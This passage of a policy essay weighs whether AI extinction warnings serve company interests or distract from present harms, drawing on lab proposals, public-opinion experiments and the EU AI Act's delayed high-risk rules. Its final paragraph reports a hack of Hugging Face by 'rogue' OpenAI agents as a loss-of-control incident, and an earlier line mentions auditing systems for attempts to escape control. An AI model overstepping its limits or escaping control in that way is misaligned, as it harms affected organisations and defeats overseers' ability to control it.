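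Many of those who warn of extinction also want much stricter rules than the companies do. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop the car rather than just slow down, as Amodei proposes.

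Some people have given up jobs at AI companies to speak out. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the race to superintelligence. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people still employed at leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

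The clearest break between those warning of extinction and the AI companies came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, whose extinction statement Amodei had signed three years earlier, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. Constantin reports that the center accuses Anthropic of dropping one of those pledges, a unilateral commitment to pause, in February.

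The signatories include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute; Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against longtermism; and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Some signatories, such as Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, have commercial interests of their own. Even so, people who fear extinction were now making a version of the corporate-interest claim. They believe that the danger is real and that a company is exploiting it, and these beliefs are compatible.

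A claim can be useful to a company and still be true. Vaccine manufacturers profit when people fear measles, but measles is still dangerous. Kayser-Bril's own comparison supports this point, because medical evidence showed that cigarettes were harmful, and the industry's profits only explained why it resisted that evidence. If AI companies gain from talk of extinction, we should give less weight to their word and more to evidence and to people who gain nothing. We can't judge how likely a catastrophe is from the companies' interests.

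### The laboratories' proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed limits on the industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

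Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators working inside each company, and would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days, as an experiment. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

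A sceptic could cite several pieces of evidence. Dave Karpf had already argued, in response to an earlier essay by Amodei, that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" because they would require competitors to do what Anthropic already does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, nonetheless thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. The sacrifices are also small. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported a finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. The new essay did not alarm investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report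 that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading.

But the proposed law would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, let states pass stricter rules, and leave the company liable for harm. Someone who wanted only the appearance of regulation would be unlikely to ask for these provisions. Amodei's plan also answers part of Karpf's criticism. Karpf had objected that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it, and Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators at AI companies too. It is still unclear who would pay the evaluators and whether they would hope to be hired by the companies they inspect.

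Publishing the essays required little sacrifice. Once Congress is considering a bill with a real blocking power, OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying will be much better evidence of what the companies want.

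## Does concern about extinction draw attention and regulation from present harms?

According to the distraction argument, warnings of extinction could distract from present harms even if everyone who issues them is sincere. The argument contains at least three claims: that the warnings make the public care less about present harms, that they draw away money and expert effort, and that they lead lawmakers to regulate the wrong things. Each could be true without the others. Chiusi's version is about Musk's priorities and doesn't settle any of the three.

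### The premises of the argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from press articles, blog posts and interviews. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
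2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. They accept that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think that ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the concern about extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they played down the risks. And companies do respond to present harms that damage their brands. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called the biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline.

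Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued that the bill overlooked the dangers of smaller models.

These examples show only that the four effects are not universal. The reconstruction is also harder to defend than it needs to be, because it requires all four effects at once. A critic could agree that ChatGPT caused the investment boom and still believe that a parliament spent its limited time on the wrong danger. Swoboda and colleagues grant that some distraction is possible. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction, so a regulator with resources for only one kind of measure would have to choose.

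### Public attention

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

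One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Across the three experiments, participants rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

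The headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's potential to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, though the smaller rise may be due to chance. In the third experiment, participants consistently considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

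In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Testing many hypotheses produces some effects by chance, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results, but the experiments make a large, immediate effect on public opinion unlikely.

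The experiments can't show how years of headlines affect people, or how legislators behave. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee has to divide its time between superintelligence and welfare software. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also treats the effect on institutions as an open question, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

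Warnings about extinction may also not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, argue that these messages have not produced sustained mobilisation, and find that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

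### Money and expert effort

The claim about money is harder to test. Loi and colleagues write that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". Their main figure is the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed to research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). It comes from a 2023 overview, and they give no comparable total for work on present harms.

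In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over how many years. That sum is only roughly comparable to the $336 million, because it was a promise by ten funders, while the $336 million was money one foundation had already directed to its cause. Even a perfect comparison would not show that one cause took money from the other. A foundation close to effective altruism that wasn't worried about AI might have bought malaria nets and still given nothing to people who investigate welfare algorithms.

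Together, the two sums equal about 2% of the $25.2 billion invested in generative AI. Far more money for studying discrimination by software could therefore come from the budgets for building AI than from the budgets for preventing extinction.

Organisations concerned with present harms did not obviously suffer after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. Two such American groups, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, received major foundation grants that year. Critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before. Swoboda and colleagues add that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew.

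This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT had increased interest in all AI topics, and interest in present harms might have grown faster without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so those made in 2023 may not yet reflect a change of priorities. The evidence rules out a collapse in interest or funding, but not a gradual decline.

Loi and colleagues give a more specific example of influence over policy. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of US Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This gave people close to effective altruism access to an important office. Supporting the distraction argument would also require knowing what Heinrich's office would otherwise have worked on. Members of both parties in Congress did address present harms in those months, introducing bills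 on privacy, workers' rights, election interference and deepfakes.

Even a good record of who received what would not settle whether spending on extinction risk is a distraction, because people disagree about how large the risk is. Spending $336 million was too much if the risk is tiny, but far too little if it is anywhere near 1 in 10.

### International summits and the AI Act

The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 was the clearest sign that a government had put extinction on its agenda. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, loss of control and related dangers, and the fourth with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing the summit to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss and air pollution to other meetings. The defence is reasonable if other meetings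 do take up AI's present harms. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In Europe, the AI Act was the main test. Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, during negotiations on the Act. She used the warning to urge members to quickly adopt a law that mostly concerned software already in use.

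The final Act bans some practices, such as scoring people by their social behaviour and, with narrow exceptions, recognising emotions in workplaces and schools. It sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that mark students' work, screen job applicants, score people's credit, decide on benefits or assess migrants. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check training data for bias and make human oversight possible. Many of the subjects that Chiusi and AlgorithmWatch have investigated are on the high-risk list.

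The Parliament and the member states' governments also added a chapter on general-purpose AI to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions problems of control among the possible dangers, so the worries of 2023 probably influenced this chapter. But the chapter left the bans and the high-risk rules in place. It also imposed duties on large developers, which both camps had demanded.

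CEPS, a Brussels think tank critical of longtermism, reached a similar view of the negotiations. Its 2024 publication *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* argues that longtermists want "the opposite of an AI Act", but finds that they had not swayed EU regulators and that the law does not mention extinction.

The Act has weak spots that trouble AlgorithmWatch, above all the exceptions for police and border authorities. Concern about extinction is a poor explanation for these, because the Commission's 2021 proposal already let the police use live face recognition in some cases, well before the pause letter. A simpler explanation is that governments wanted to keep tools for policing and border control.

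### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The most serious setback for people concerned with present harms came in 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules. It became law on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before those rules were due to apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline that its research service updated in October, lists the current dates.

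| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as exams, hiring, credit and migration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

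The postponement will still matter after the rules begin, because a system already on the market by then need not meet them until its design changes significantly. A company could start selling a credit-scoring program in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years. The woman in Hesse who could not pay by invoice would gain little from the new rules if her retailer's agency used such a program.

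In the regulation's preamble, the European Union says it delayed the rules because the technical standards for how companies should comply were late, many national authorities were not ready, and the cost of applying the rules on time had become too high. When the European Commission proposed the changes, it also said that such problems could slow innovation.

According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

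Competitiveness was part of the politics too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that talk of "simplification", "burden reduction" and European competitiveness surrounded the change. She considers the Act too demanding and complains that the new law only buys time. Its preamble mentions competitiveness in connection with simpler standards, but not as a reason for the new dates. Von der Leyen announced a report on Europe's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, in the same 2023 speech in which she quoted the extinction statement. Raposo thinks the language of 2026 echoes Draghi's report.

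None of these official reasons involves extinction. The timing also fits the distraction argument poorly. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation that also calls existential risk a distraction, describes the change from Britain's "safety" summit in 2023 to an "action" summit in Paris in early 2025. By then, governments were talking less about catastrophe and more about using AI. Yet in November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules on present harms. If talk of extinction had been holding those rules back, they should have done better once it died down.

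A supporter of the distraction argument can point to the duties for general-purpose models, which the 2026 amendments left in place, as the law firm Steptoe notes. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that Yoshua Bengio, who signed both appeals of 2023, had chaired a working group on the code of practice for these models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. That month, the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out, a duty that now begins in December 2027. AlgorithmWatch has been developing its own tools for such assessments.

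This contrast could mean that officials put the most powerful models first, but the two sets of rules also needed different preparation. Developers of general-purpose models could follow the code of practice, and the Commission supervises them itself. The high-risk rules depended on standards from outside bodies and on authorities in 27 countries. Records showing that the Commission had moved staff from the high-risk rules to the code of practice would be good evidence of distraction. The reasons given for the delay suggest that it came from missing standards and authorities, and that concern about competitiveness made politicians more willing to wait.

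Lobbying may also have contributed. The publicly stated reasons don't rule it out, and companies that sell high-risk systems stood to benefit from more time. But many of these companies sell software for hiring, banking or schools, and have nothing to do with warnings about superintelligence. Kayser-Bril suspects that the largest AI companies talked about extinction to protect themselves from the AI Act. If so, the tactic worked badly, because the duties for their own models took effect on time.

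The 2026 law also added a ban aimed at a present harm. Since 2 December, nobody may market an AI system in the EU that is meant to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The politicians who delayed protection against unfair credit scores acted fairly quickly against "nudification" apps, so a lack of interest in present harms cannot fully explain the delay.

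### Remedies for both kinds of harm

Concern about extinction competes less with concern about present harms if the same measures reduce both. Brauner and Chan, who helped prepare the extinction statement, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that present harms and extinction risk have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what people intend. For example, an American health system wanted to give care to the patients who needed it most, but its software measured need by past spending. Less had been spent on Black patients, so the software discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan fear that much more capable systems could also pursue the wrong goal, with far worse results.

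The other common cause is pressure to deploy systems quickly with too little accountability. In the name of efficiency, the Dutch tax authority used AI-based risk profiles that led it to wrongly accuse families of fraud, pushing tens of thousands of them into poverty. Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and a shift of funding from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its effects on society.

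Audits are the most convincing remedy for both present harms and extinction risk. The same inspectors could have the right to enter a company, see its data and publish their findings, whether they are testing a system for racial bias or for attempts to escape control. Oversight of computing power is less useful to AlgorithmWatch. Ofqual's grading formula needed very little computing power and the online form that rejected Mr Li's surname needed almost none, so a law that covered only large training runs would miss both.

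Loi and colleagues agree that work on extinction risk and work on present harms could in theory inform each other. They argue that this "breaks down" when longtermists treat existential risk as categorically more important. If a regulator had ten inspectors, a strong longtermist who thought that each one could slightly lower the risk of extinction would send all ten to the AI laboratories, along with any hired later. Present harms would get attention only when addressing them also reduced that risk.

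This is a good objection to letting strong longtermists decide how to use the inspectors. It is a weaker objection to cooperating with them on a law, since a longtermist and a civil rights lawyer can both vote for audits for different reasons. It also does not apply to people who fear extinction but are not strong longtermists and care about other harms in their own right. A law can reduce the conflict further by assigning separate duties and budgets. The AI Act partly does this by putting the Commission in charge of general-purpose models and national authorities in charge of most high-risk systems.

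The line between present and distant harms has also become less clear. In Uuk's newsletter, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, refers to a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by "rogue" OpenAI agents and warns that such incidents are likely to recur. Loss of control, one of the distant dangers in the 2023 debate, had by late 2026 caused damage that a regulator could investigate. The Commission was asking the companies how often it had happened and where in the EU.
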